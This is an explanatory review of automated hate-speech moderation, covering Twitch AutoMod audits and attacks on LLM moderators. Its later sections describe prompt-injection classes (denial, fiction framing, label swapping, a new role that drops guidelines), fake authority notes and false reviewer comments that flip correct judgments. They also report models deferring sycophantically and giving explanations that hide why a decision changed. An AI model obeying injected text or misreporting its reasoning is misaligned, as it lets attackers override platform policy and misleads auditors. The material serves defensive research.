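*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) tested repeated training against people who keep adapting. Trained annotators wrote English texts meant to fool a hate speech classifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the texts, and the annotators tried to fool that one. They succeeded with 54.7% of their texts in the first round, 34.3% in the second, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth. The last two figures may understate the models' improvement, because the annotators were getting better too.

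The annotators also wrote harmless texts that the model might wrongly flag, often by changing a few words of a hateful one. In a separate test, the model from the second round recognized 91% of hateful texts but only 67% of harmless ones, an overcorrection like GPT-4o-mini's. By the fourth round, the figures were 95% and 93%. Some of this improvement could be due to the test covering weaknesses similar to those the researchers had told the annotators to exploit. The project took 20 annotators four months, and a platform would have to keep repeating this work as its users found new ways to disguise hateful texts.

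## Twitch AutoMod: missed hate and blocked harmless speech

Unlike EvoHarmBench, an audit of Twitch, a live-streaming platform where viewers chat beside the video, tested harmless messages as well as harmful ones. Twitch's chat filter, AutoMod, missed most of the hateful messages and held back supportive ones. Both errors seem to happen because the filter reacts to particular words.

Twitch (2016) launched AutoMod with four levels of strictness for streamers to choose from. The current version uses machine learning and has separate settings for different kinds of content. AutoMod holds flagged messages in a queue until the streamer or a volunteer moderator allows or denies them. A harmless message flagged by mistake is therefore delayed rather than deleted, but in a fast chat it may no longer make sense by the time it appears, and it never appears if nobody reviews it.

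### Three bots in a private channel

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 large platforms to find one they could audit. It needed its own machine-learning text filter and a place to post hateful messages that no outsider would see. They chose Twitch, where they could run streams that only their own accounts watched. One bot posted messages, a second recorded what a viewer would see, and a third received Twitch's notices about held messages, which included the category and the words that had triggered the filter.

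The bots sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the material came from four research datasets with more than 107,000 comments in total. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the auditors needed about 30 accounts.

Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor triggered a notice. Most of them contained specific slurs, and the auditors suspect that a platform-wide filter removes such messages before they reach AutoMod. The auditors counted the missing messages as caught, so their results cover AutoMod and any such filter together.

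AutoMod has four filters for discrimination, covering disability, misogyny, race, ethnicity and religion, and sex, sexuality and gender. With all four at the strictest setting, the results were:

| Dataset | Content | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts that people wrote to fool a classifier | 41% | 41% |
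| ToxiGen | Machine-written text, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts with indirect hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

DynaHate comes from *Learning from the Worst*, whose annotators also turned hateful texts into harmless ones by changing a few words. AutoMod flagged 41% of the hateful texts and 41% of the harmless ones, so on this dataset it did no better than picking messages at random. Its precision was 54%, the same as the share of DynaHate texts that are hateful.

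The auditors asked a language model which of AutoMod's errors contained swear words. About 90% of the missed messages had none, while 73% of the harmless DynaHate texts AutoMod flagged had at least one. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the harmless texts AutoMod allowed also contained swearing.

The auditors also tested each filter separately on the kind of hate it should catch:

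| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22% | 44% | 3% | 11% |
| Misogyny | 27% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32% | 25% | 6% | 18% |

The disability filter has the lowest average, mainly because 78% of the disability examples come from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly. On DynaHate, it did best. How openly a message expressed hate affected the filters' performance more than which group it attacked.

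Filtering by word can still protect some groups better than others. When the auditors turned off the filter for race, ethnicity and religion, the earlier platform-wide filter accounted for 37% of the hateful messages caught that targeted Black people, compared with 6% for Jewish people and 9% for Muslims. One notorious slur was very common among the messages it removed.

### Changing the word and keeping the message

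In the first of three case studies, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts without slurs that AutoMod had missed. They replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group and resent them, and AutoMod caught all 110.

The posts were already hostile, so a filter that could detect hostile meaning should have caught them without the slur. On the forum that bans accusations of cheating, a similar failure would be allowing "player two isn't aiming for themselves" but blocking the same accusation once it includes the word "hacker". The experiment shows that adding a slur was enough to change the outcome, but not which part of Twitch's system was responsible, since the platform-wide filter may have stopped some of the altered posts before they reached AutoMod.

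For the second case study, the auditors chose 50 sensitive words or phrases and had GPT-4o write one sentence with each in its normal spelling and six with spellings altered to be harder to recognize. Twitch caught every sentence with the normal spelling. It caught 42% of those with phonetic respellings, about 20% of those with added spaces or punctuation, and 4% of those where symbols hid some letters. It caught none of the reversed words, but readers would probably struggle with those too. For a few very common slurs, it recognized every alteration except reversal.

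These drops are much larger than the ones Yang and colleagues found when they misspelled words in texts given to GPT-4o and Gemini. The tests used different texts, but a filter that depends on a few words has little other basis for blocking a message when it can't recognize them.

### Support and education

Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" if the intent is clear. To test this in the third case study, the auditors picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that aren't slurs and had GPT-4o use each in ten positive, educational or neutral sentences. Twitch flagged 89.5% of these 200 sentences at AutoMod's middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. One of the sentences said that all LGBTQ people should live freely, and another called for educating people about the dangers of the terrorist group ISIS.

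The auditors chose sensitive phrases for this test, so the result doesn't mean that AutoMod blocks nine in ten supportive messages in general. Some of the sentences also contained mild swearing that a streamer might want to hold back. In the four datasets, Twitch passed 84% of the harmless messages. But people who discuss discrimination, religion or their own identity use sensitive words more often than most, so errors that look rare across the whole chat can be frequent for them.

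Making AutoMod stricter caught little more indirect hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, moving from the middle setting to the strictest raised the share of hateful posts caught from 6.3% to 6.4%. The same change cut the number of harmless sentences let through from 21 of 200 to 3.

Relying on a word list can cause a filter both to miss hate and to block harmless speech. Suppose a filter flags every message that contains a listed word and passes everything else. Its recall is the share of hateful messages that contain a listed word, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that do. Adding a group's name to the list catches more attacks on that group, but also flags more harmless messages from its members. Normalization would help the filter recognize disguised slurs, but not insults that contain no listed word, and it wouldn't explain why someone used a word.

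AutoMod is a learned classifier and must be more complicated than this, but classifiers can learn to behave similarly from their training data. If most examples that mention gay people are hateful, a model can learn to treat the word "gay" as evidence of hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They ran the tests in 2024, so the services may have changed since.

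One experiment changed only the name of the group in a sentence, for example by replacing a minority with the corresponding majority. The names of most minorities raised the hate score on average, and the effect was strongest for LGBTQ people. In a particularly bad result, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful.

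### Changes at Twitch

Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication. Twitch doesn't seem to have replied publicly, but it has since changed AutoMod. Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation* describes a tool that lets streamers enter a phrase and see whether their settings would allow, hold or block it. A streamer could use it to find supportive phrases that AutoMod blocks. It could also help people look for spellings that AutoMod misses, though the audit shows they could already do this in a private channel.

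In May 2026, Twitch's *Community First* (2026) announced that AutoMod was getting "smart detection", a model that it says "understands context and nuance" and learns whenever a moderator takes action. The auditors didn't test an earlier version, which was in beta at the time, because it needed human moderators to learn from. Twitch gave no error rates, so it's unclear how far the audit's results still apply. Learning from moderators could fix errors they notice, but the model can't learn from a supportive message that stays in the queue unread.

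### Can a written policy separate use from purpose?

An LLM moderator can be given a written policy that allows a word in one context and prohibits it in another. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's rules to seven open language models and tested them on 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod. But their F1 scores imply that they also flagged roughly a fifth to a third of the harmless messages, compared with about a sixth for AutoMod.

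Reclaimed slurs are a harder test. Some members of the targeted group now use these insults among themselves to express pride or closeness. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs. One targets Black people, one targets gay men, and the third is a common insult for women. The systems were four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation models, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Chance and Chang also tested Google's older Perspective API for comparison.

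Each system had to decide whether a post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. Some moderation models can't answer that question, so the study counted any flag from them as "derogatory". The posts and human labels came from an earlier project, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which six to nine members of the relevant community judged each post.

None of the systems did well. Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority labeled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model built for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed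 use and nearly every derogatory one.

The definitions improved the F1 scores of four systems by 0.11 to 0.27, but made two general-purpose models worse. The improvement didn't necessarily come from better judgment, since much of the effect on ShieldGemma was like raising the threshold for flagging a post. The researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. This lowered its average estimate of the probability that a post broke the rules by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 that a system would get by always answering "reclaimed".

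For the other systems, the longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the shorter prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this assumption rather than the definitions.

Chance and Chang report that the systems did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly all of them agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another either. On a scale where 0 again means chance agreement, their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed was −0.03 for this slur, 0.10 for the slur against gay men and 0.21 for the insult for women. The systems' results followed the same order. When the majority label is that unreliable, even a model that interpreted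 the posts very well could score close to zero.

A different measurement gives better evidence of a problem for Black users. Chance and colleagues asked the annotators whether they would want a moderator to report each post if its author belonged to the community, and then if the author didn't. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for the post. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was a member and 0.14 if the author was an outsider, so Perspective scored the posts as though outsiders had written them.

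No policy can fully solve this, because a short post often doesn't reveal who wrote it or how its readers know the author. But a better model could avoid some simpler mistakes. For example, Perspective gave a high score to a post that used a British word for cigarettes, which is also a slur, to describe smoking 20 at once. The general-purpose models that Chance and Chang tested are old or small, so today's best models may do better, especially on posts whose context makes the meaning clear.

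### Harmless messages in a robustness test

Tests of evasion usually measure how many disguised violations a moderator misses. A platform can improve that number by flagging more messages of every kind, as Yang, Cui and colleagues found when they trained GPT-4o-mini on disguised examples. Suppose the games forum, with 200 accusations of cheating among 10,000 messages, installs a filter that catches 60 more accusations but wrongly flags 200 more harmless messages. A test made up only of disguised accusations would show the extra catches but not the wrongly flagged messages. Adding a second filter to catch what the first one misses can also increase both.

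The harmless messages in a test also need to resemble the violations. AutoMod wrongly blocked 16% of ordinary harmless messages, but about 90% or more of supportive sentences with sensitive words. A useful test would pair each violation with a harmless message that shares its key words, such as "player two is a hacker" and "I saw a film about a hacker", and run both at the same setting.

The Twitch auditors also altered the spelling of sensitive phrases, but didn't report how AutoMod treated equally odd spellings in harmless messages. A filter that flagged every unusual spelling would have caught all their altered phrases, along with typing mistakes and jokes. Testing "my little brother wants to be a h4cker" alongside the disguised accusation would show whether the filter responded to the meaning or only to the unusual spelling.

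Testers should report both error rates for each group of users, because an average can hide a result like Google's 385 flags out of 400. For reclaimed language, they should also report how often people from the community agree with each other. If those people are split over a post, counting either answer as an error is a poor measure of the moderator, and the platform still has to decide whose judgment to follow.

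## Posts that contain instructions to the moderator

An LLM moderator can fail by missing a euphemism, but also by following instructions in a post it has understood correctly, which is called prompt injection. On the forum that bans accusations of cheating, a player might write "player two is a hacker" and then add a line telling the moderator to approve the message. A word list that only looks for "hacker" would still block the post, but an LLM might follow the added line and approve it.

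### Policy and post in one stream

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the input to an LLM moderator as a formula:

q = concat(instruction; policy; content)

"Concat" means joined end to end. The platform writes the first two parts and a stranger writes the third. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) points out that a prompt doesn't strictly separate instructions from data, so the model has to infer which is which. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) lists prompt injection as one reason a policy in a prompt isn't a stable enough moderator by itself.

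In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much models rely on the markers that show whether a passage came from the operator, the user or an outside source such as a web page. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text under different markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. They then gave several models text that sounded like a user's message but carried the marker for an outside source. The probes mostly classified it as a user's message and assigned the outside source a probability of only about 9% to 20%.

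The models seem to infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the speaker was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Ye and colleagues didn't test moderators, but an LLM moderator uses the same kind of model as the ones they tested. If a line in a post sounds like it came from the operator, the model may treat it as having the operator's authority. The attacker also needs only one wrong label, while someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has to get a whole forbidden answer out of it.

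### Four classes of injected text

The benchmark *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 20 LLMs as moderators, but tried prompt injection on only one, DeepSeek-v3.1, with its reasoning mode turned off. In the first of two tasks, the model had to name every violation in 1,400 texts, choosing from 12 categories such as insults and graphic violence. In the second, it had to apply four sets of rules to 2,000 texts. For instance, the rules for an esports chat allowed general insults, while those for shopping reviews prohibited them.

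For the first task, the researchers used four classes of injected text. One simply denied that the text broke any rule, and another presented it as fiction. A third told the model to swap its labels, and the fourth gave the model a new role in which its usual guidelines didn't apply. The results were:

| Injected text | Average F1 over the 12 categories | Share of violations found | "Safety accuracy" |
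|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 86% | 97% |
| Denial | 0.56 | 83% | 96% |
| Presented as fiction | 0.54 | 80% | 93% |
| Swapped labels | 0.53 | 78% | 89% |
| New role | 0.42 | 64% | 72% |

The last column, safety accuracy, probably shows how often the model was right about whether a text was safe, across all 1,400 texts. Dong and colleagues define it as the share of harmless texts that the model passes, but the more precise values elsewhere in the paper correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 1,400, not out of the 420 harmless ones. Their definition would also mean that the new role made the model wrongly flag 28% of harmless texts instead of 3%, an odd result for an attack meant to get posts approved. The paper doesn't report how many violating posts the model approved because of the injected text, which is the figure a platform would most want.

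A denial probably did little because the model can check it against the rest of the post. If a player writes that their message breaks no rule and then accuses player two of cheating, the accusation is still there. A new role changes the model's task without changing the evidence, and nothing else in the post contradicts it. Dong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the new persona overrode the model's safety training.

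However, the text that assigned the new role also told the model to disregard its guidelines, so the test can't separate the two effects. The text about swapping labels was also an instruction but did much less damage, so being an instruction wasn't enough by itself. The paper gives only one wording for each class, and another wording might have changed the ranking.

### When the post imitates the platform's rules

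For the second task, the researchers wrote text that imitated a system-level notice about the moderation rules. The average F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58. Dong and colleagues conclude that the model mainly struggled to apply changing rules and wasn't especially easy to override.

The F1 score may understate the attack's effect. The model's precision was only 0.44 without injection, so it was flagging far too many posts that the rules allowed. Text that made it flag fewer posts of every kind would remove some of those false positives along with correct flags. Because F1 combines precision and recall, recall can be estimated from the published averages at about 95% without injection and between 80% and 85% with the imitated notice. That would mean the model went from missing about one violating post in 20 to missing one in five to seven. Even the plain denial, which left F1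 at 0.60 in this task, seems to have lowered recall somewhat. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages over four sets of rules, but they make it doubtful that the attack had almost no effect.

DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of the three models that labeled the benchmark's texts, and people decided only the cases in which all three disagreed, so its scores without injection are probably too high. The benchmark also put the policy and the post in the same user message, with only a heading between them, so nothing showed the model that a stranger had written the post. A platform that puts its policy in the system message, as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard, might get better results.

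### Marking the post as data

The best evidence on posts that contain instructions to the moderator comes from a task other than moderation. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three recent LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) to sort news articles into four topics. They added a note to each article claiming that someone in authority had already confirmed a specific wrong topic. In their first run, the note changed between 23% and 60% of the labels to the one it named. A stronger note, which also called the topic certain and told the model to give it full probability, changed 99% to 100%.

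The plain note made a false claim but gave no order, yet it worked far better than the denial did on DeepSeek-v3.1. This may be partly because a confirmed topic is normal on a news article, while a post's claim to be harmless is easy to doubt. The comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks and models also differ.

A short warning that the article was untrusted and might contain instructions had almost no effect on the stronger note, which still changed at least 99% of labels. Fuller rules worked much better. The researchers put markers before and after the article and told the model to treat everything between them as data. The note then changed 2% of labels for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, which received the rules in the system message, but 33% for GPT-6 Luna, which received them after the question. When Yao and colleagues moved the rules to GPT-6 Luna's system message, its rate dropped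 to 3%.

The placement of the rules mattered even more against text written specifically to defeat the markers. The most effective such text changed 89% of GPT-6 Luna's labels when the rules came after the question, and 4% or less when the rules were in the system message. Adding the rules changed accuracy on ordinary articles by at most one percentage point.

The result is encouraging, but Yao and colleagues compared placements on only one model and tried only three handwritten texts against the markers. Someone who could test hundreds of versions might find one that works better.

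They also found that platforms that send only uncertain decisions to people can miss these errors. They set a confidence threshold meant to send about 5% of ordinary articles to review. In the first run with GPT-6 Luna, the plain note changed 114 of 189 labels, and 76 of the wrong answers were confident enough to skip review. The stronger note changed 187 labels, and 186 of the wrong answers skipped review. Asking a second LLM didn't help, because it gave the same wrong answer at least 99% of the time.

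### Training models to rank instructions

Such rules carry more weight in the system message because developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI ranks the system message first, followed by the developer, the user and text from outside tools. For example, if the system message contains an instruction to keep a PIN secret, the model should refuse to reveal it to a user.

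Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to apply this order under attack. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message that conflicted with a higher-ranked one, tested it on GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result. A program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-ranked instruction, and the training rewarded it if it had. Across 16 tests, the average share of attacks that GPT-5-Mini resisted rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

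The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, lowering its win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%. The researchers also had to include harmless requests, and count refusals of them as failures, to discourage the model from refusing anything that merely looked like an attack. A moderator would need similar examples, such as a post that says "mods, please don't delete this" but breaks no rule.

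None of these tests covered moderation, and people still succeeded in about one attempt in eight. A model can also lose this resistance when developers train it for something else. This may have happened with gpt-oss-safeguard, which did worse than its parent models on OpenAI's earlier test of conflicting instructions.

A model that ranks the platform's policy above other instructions can still accept a false statement, such as a misleading comment from a supposed reviewer. The comment doesn't conflict with the policy, so the ranking gives the model no reason to reject it.

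### A fixed list of answers

Many platforms restrict the moderator to a label, or to a label and a short reason in a fixed format. This makes the output easier for software to process and keeps the model from writing something harmful. An attacker can still get a post approved, because "no violation" has to be one of the permitted answers. DeepSeek-v3.1 had to answer in a fixed format throughout the GMP tests, and the new role still made its moderation considerably worse.

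*Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options and cannot write free text, on 510 existing attacks on AI agents that had been converted into multiple-choice decisions. The injected text shifted Jev's probabilities but seldom changed its final choice. The paper still concludes that restricting a model's possible answers isn't enough to establish that it resists such attacks. Jev differs from ordinary LLMs in its training as well as its output, so its good results don't show that the same restriction would protect another model.

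### A separate detector

A platform can also check each post for injected instructions before the moderator judges it. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested guard models for this task with data from a British experiment in group decision-making. In the experiment, groups of about five people wrote opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and an LLM summarized each group's view. The simulated attacks replaced one participant's opinion with an instruction to the LLM.

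The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions. It did substantially better than both the guard model Qwen3Guard and a set of grammar rules that looked for commands. Part of its lead over Qwen3Guard may come from the fact that Gudiño-Rosero gave gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy against trying to influence the AI, whereas Qwen3Guard relied on its built-in category for jailbreaks.

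The test was also fairly easy. The injected texts came from 40 templates in five styles, and the policy described several of their aims. The opinions were answers to political questions, which rarely contain anything resembling an instruction to a computer. Forum posts more often contain commands meant for other people, such as "Ignore player two, he does this every game."

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AlignSentinel* that existing detectors typically treat any text containing an instruction as an attack. Their own detector has a separate class for instructions that are compatible with the model's task, and they report that it performs much better than earlier detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes training data with a similar purpose, which includes harmless uses of "ignore" and "override" and questions about what prompt injection is. *PIDS-Bench*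 (2026) scores detectors on both missed attacks and false alarms.

As with coded language, most flags can be wrong when messages that try to instruct the moderator are rare. If the forum has 10 such messages among 10,000, a detector that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 100 false alarms. Its flags therefore justify human review but not automatic deletion.

Catching the injected text doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. Without a defense, the attacks changed the position of 57.9% of the group statements written by a small Llama model. Deleting the texts that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only reduced this to 47.7%. Fewer than 1% of the injected texts escaped detection, so most of the remaining errors must have had another cause. Most likely, the Llama model was bad at working out what the majority thought, especially with one opinion missing.

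Gudiño-Rosero then had another model convert each opinion into a position with a list of reasons, which reduced the rate to 41.6%. Training the Llama model to count the positions before writing reduced it to 20.2%. But these defenses also changed about 15% of the statements when there was no attack. A moderation platform has an easier option, since it can hold a suspicious post for human review and doesn't need to produce an answer from what remains.

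The detector is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too. Gudiño-Rosero warns that people will study any published detector and write texts that get past it.

### Models that follow fewer instructions

Fixed rules offer the strongest protection against embedded instructions. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens plans for writing genomes, reads only structured fields, so its failure rate when extra text is added to a plan is zero by design. A platform could apply similar rules to the age of an account or the number of complaints about it. But judging what a post means requires reading its free text.

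Models built only to choose between options resisted the false notes better than LLMs did, though not reliably. In the tests on news articles, the plain note changed about 1% of labels from Microsoft-Decision-1 and 7% to 10% of Jev's. The stronger note changed about 75% of labels from Microsoft's model and 11% to 16% of Jev's. With the brief warning that failed on the LLMs, Microsoft's model changed none of 384 labels in response to the note. But Yao and colleagues then used an automated search to find more effective combinations of text, which changed 95% of labels from Microsoft's model and 78% of Jev's. Microsoft built its model from an ordinary LLM, which may be why it still responds to some of the same text.

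Guard models also seem to resist plain instructions fairly well. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that instructions alone got at most 7% of harmful requests past four of five guard models and 20% past the fifth. Other kinds of added text got past all five, in some cases by leading the guard to judge the wrong text. Retraining one guard reduced the success rate of such attacks from 75% to less than 2%, but an automated search with access to the retrained guard's scores still got 47 of 50 requests past it.

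A post can't change the role of a small classifier that never learned to follow instructions, but the classifier still calculates its score from all the words it receives, including those the attacker adds. In *Overflip* (2026), five of nine small guard models changed at least one verdict from malicious to harmless after alterations that contained no instructions. On the games forum, such a classifier wouldn't follow a line addressed to the moderator, but the extra words could still lower the score of the accusation beside it.

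## Reviewer feedback that reverses a correct judgment

Reviewer feedback can make an LLM moderator reverse a correct judgment, even if the moderator ignores instructions inside posts. In some pipelines, a model judges a post, a human reviewer comments on the judgment, and the model decides again. Suppose the games forum's moderator correctly flags "player two is a h4cker". If someone posing as a reviewer replies that the two players are friends who are joking, the model may withdraw the flag even though it can't check the claim.

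In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (August 2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewer feedback could reverse a model's correct judgment about hate speech. The model first labeled a post "hateful" or "normal". It then saw the post again, with its own label and a comment supposedly written by a trained human annotator who disagreed. The researchers made up the comments, which always argued for the wrong label, either that a hateful post was normal (whitewashing) or that a normal post was hateful (smearing).

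The simplest comments only disagreed. A second kind added a narrower or broader definition of "hateful", a third added a misleading reason to read that particular post differently, and a fourth added both. GPT-5.1 drafted the reasons, and people checked that they were relevant and plausible.

### Similar starting accuracy, different resistance

The posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which the Twitch auditors also used. Half of the test posts were hateful. These are the accuracy figures for SBIC:

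| Model | First judgment | After bare disagreement | After the most damaging objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% |

The combined objection lowered scores the most for every model except Gemini, which did worst with the shifted definition alone. Random guessing would score 50%, but a model that always gave in would score 0%, because every objection pointed to the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 abandoned about a quarter of its correct judgments, Gemini nearly half and Claude more than half.

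The three models' initial accuracies were within two points of one another. Claude's was the highest, but disagreement alone lowered it by 44 points, compared with three for GPT-5.1. The first judgment tests how well a model reads a post, while the second also depends on how much weight it gives to someone else's opinion. Newer models have since succeeded all three and may be more or less resistant.

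Larger models weren't safer either. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the largest had the highest starting accuracy (79%) and the lowest after the combined objection (20%). The smallest was still 43% accurate, but mainly because it called most posts hateful, and it got only 5% of the harmless ones right.

The study always attributed the objection to a trained annotator, so it can't show how much of the effect came from that claim of authority. Other research suggests such claims matter. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that a note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer reversed 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that wrong endorsements misled models more when the supposed endorser had more expertise, and made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

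Developers already train models to avoid sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily. This training may not be enough to protect a moderator, because Kumar and Chopra could reduce deference to a source without reducing agreement with users as much, and vice versa.

### Why harmless posts were easier to condemn

Most of the models were more likely to reverse a correct judgment when the objection called a harmless post hateful than when it called a hateful post harmless. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the combined objection reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 76% to 61% on hateful posts and from 77% to 45% on harmless ones. But on SBIC, GPT-5.1 and Claude lost slightly more accuracy on hateful posts under the strongest attacks against them, and Llama was consistently more likely to reverse its judgment of hateful posts.

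The objections for the two directions used different definitions and reasons, so one set might have been more convincing. But the bare disagreement used the same wording in both directions except for the label, and it still reduced Gemini's SBIC accuracy by 33 points on harmless posts and only 7 on hateful ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that hateful posts often contain clear signs of hostility, while an accusation against a harmless post must rely on weak or ambiguous cues, which different models interpret differently. This fits the finding that, after the false comments, the models agreed with one another more often on hateful posts and less often on harmless ones.

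When a reviewer calls a hateful post a joke, the model can usually cite something in the post to support its original judgment. This is harder when a reviewer claims that a harmless post has a hidden meaning, because the post seldom contains proof that it doesn't. On the forum, a supposed reviewer could claim that "I saw a film about a hacker" is a hint about player two, and nothing in the sentence rules that out.

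Some of the dataset's labels are also hard to defend from the text alone. One post labeled hateful merely hopes that everything goes well at Berkeley that day. When the right answer depends on missing context, a model may be reasonable to defer to a reviewer who seems to have it, so not every reversal shows poor judgment. Missing context doesn't explain why the models differ so much, since they all judged posts from the same datasets.

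### Asking the model to think again

Lu and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B would recover from a false comment if asked to reconsider. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed by no more than 5.5%, probably because it had already fallen so far.

The request gave the model no new reason to return to its first answer, and the false comment and the revised answer were still in the conversation. If the model had kept its first answer, the request's opening words, "Despite that", could also suggest that it should now change its mind.

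Simply asking a model again can change its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models. Lu and colleagues didn't report what happens when a model gets the neutral request without a false comment first, so their result doesn't separate the comment's lasting influence from the effect of being asked again.

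A model's explanations may not reveal that reviewer feedback changed its decision. When Qwen3-8B was asked about its decisions after a shifted definition, about a third of its explanations for the Implicit Hate Corpus cited evidence from the post that supported the supposed reviewer's label. Only 8% acknowledged that the decision had changed. Someone auditing these explanations could easily think the model had based its decision on the post alone.

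### Defenses and what remained

The researchers tested three simple defenses against the combined objection on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The first added a comment from another reviewer that supported the correct label with its own definition and reason. Accuracy on SBIC rose to 54% for Qwen and 61% for Gemma.

The defense looks better than it is because Qwen now called about 96% of the posts hateful and Gemma about 87%. A model that called every post hateful would have scored 50%. A platform also couldn't reproduce this defense exactly, because it wouldn't know which label was correct.

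The other two defenses were follow-up messages. Telling the model to ignore any instructions inside the comment raised accuracy by 6 points for Qwen and 3 for Gemma. Telling it to set the comment aside and judge only the post raised Qwen's accuracy from 22% to 44%, still far below its original 76%, and Gemma's by only about 2 points.

Retraining worked much better. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on examples of judgments followed by objections. On SBIC, the retrained Qwen3-8B scored 87.6% before the combined objection and 84.6% after it. Llama 3.1 8B, which had fallen to 4% before retraining, now scored 86% after the objection. Across both datasets, the objection still lowered the retrained models' accuracy by an average of 4.3% on harmless posts and 0.6% on hateful ones.

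However, the researchers didn't report whether the retrained models still accepted correct feedback. A model could score this well by ignoring all feedback, which would make the reviews useless to the platform. The researchers also didn't test any of the defenses on GPT-5.1, Gemini or Claude.

### Honest corrections use the same channel

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues gave models comments that supported the correct label, with the same kinds of definitions and reasons. The accuracy figures for SBIC imply roughly the following:

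| Model and comment | Correct judgments overturned by false comments | Wrong judgments fixed by correct comments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, bare disagreement | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, definition and reason | 71% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, bare disagreement | 5% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, definition and reason | 42% | 78% |

The models accepted correct comments more often than false ones. But more detailed comments had more influence whether they were right or wrong, and Qwen accepted more of the detailed false comments than of the correct ones that only stated disagreement.

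Whether feedback helps overall depends on how much of it is false. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for models that face the same challenge on every question. It can be adapted to a mixture of correct and false comments:

Change in accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − a)c − pak

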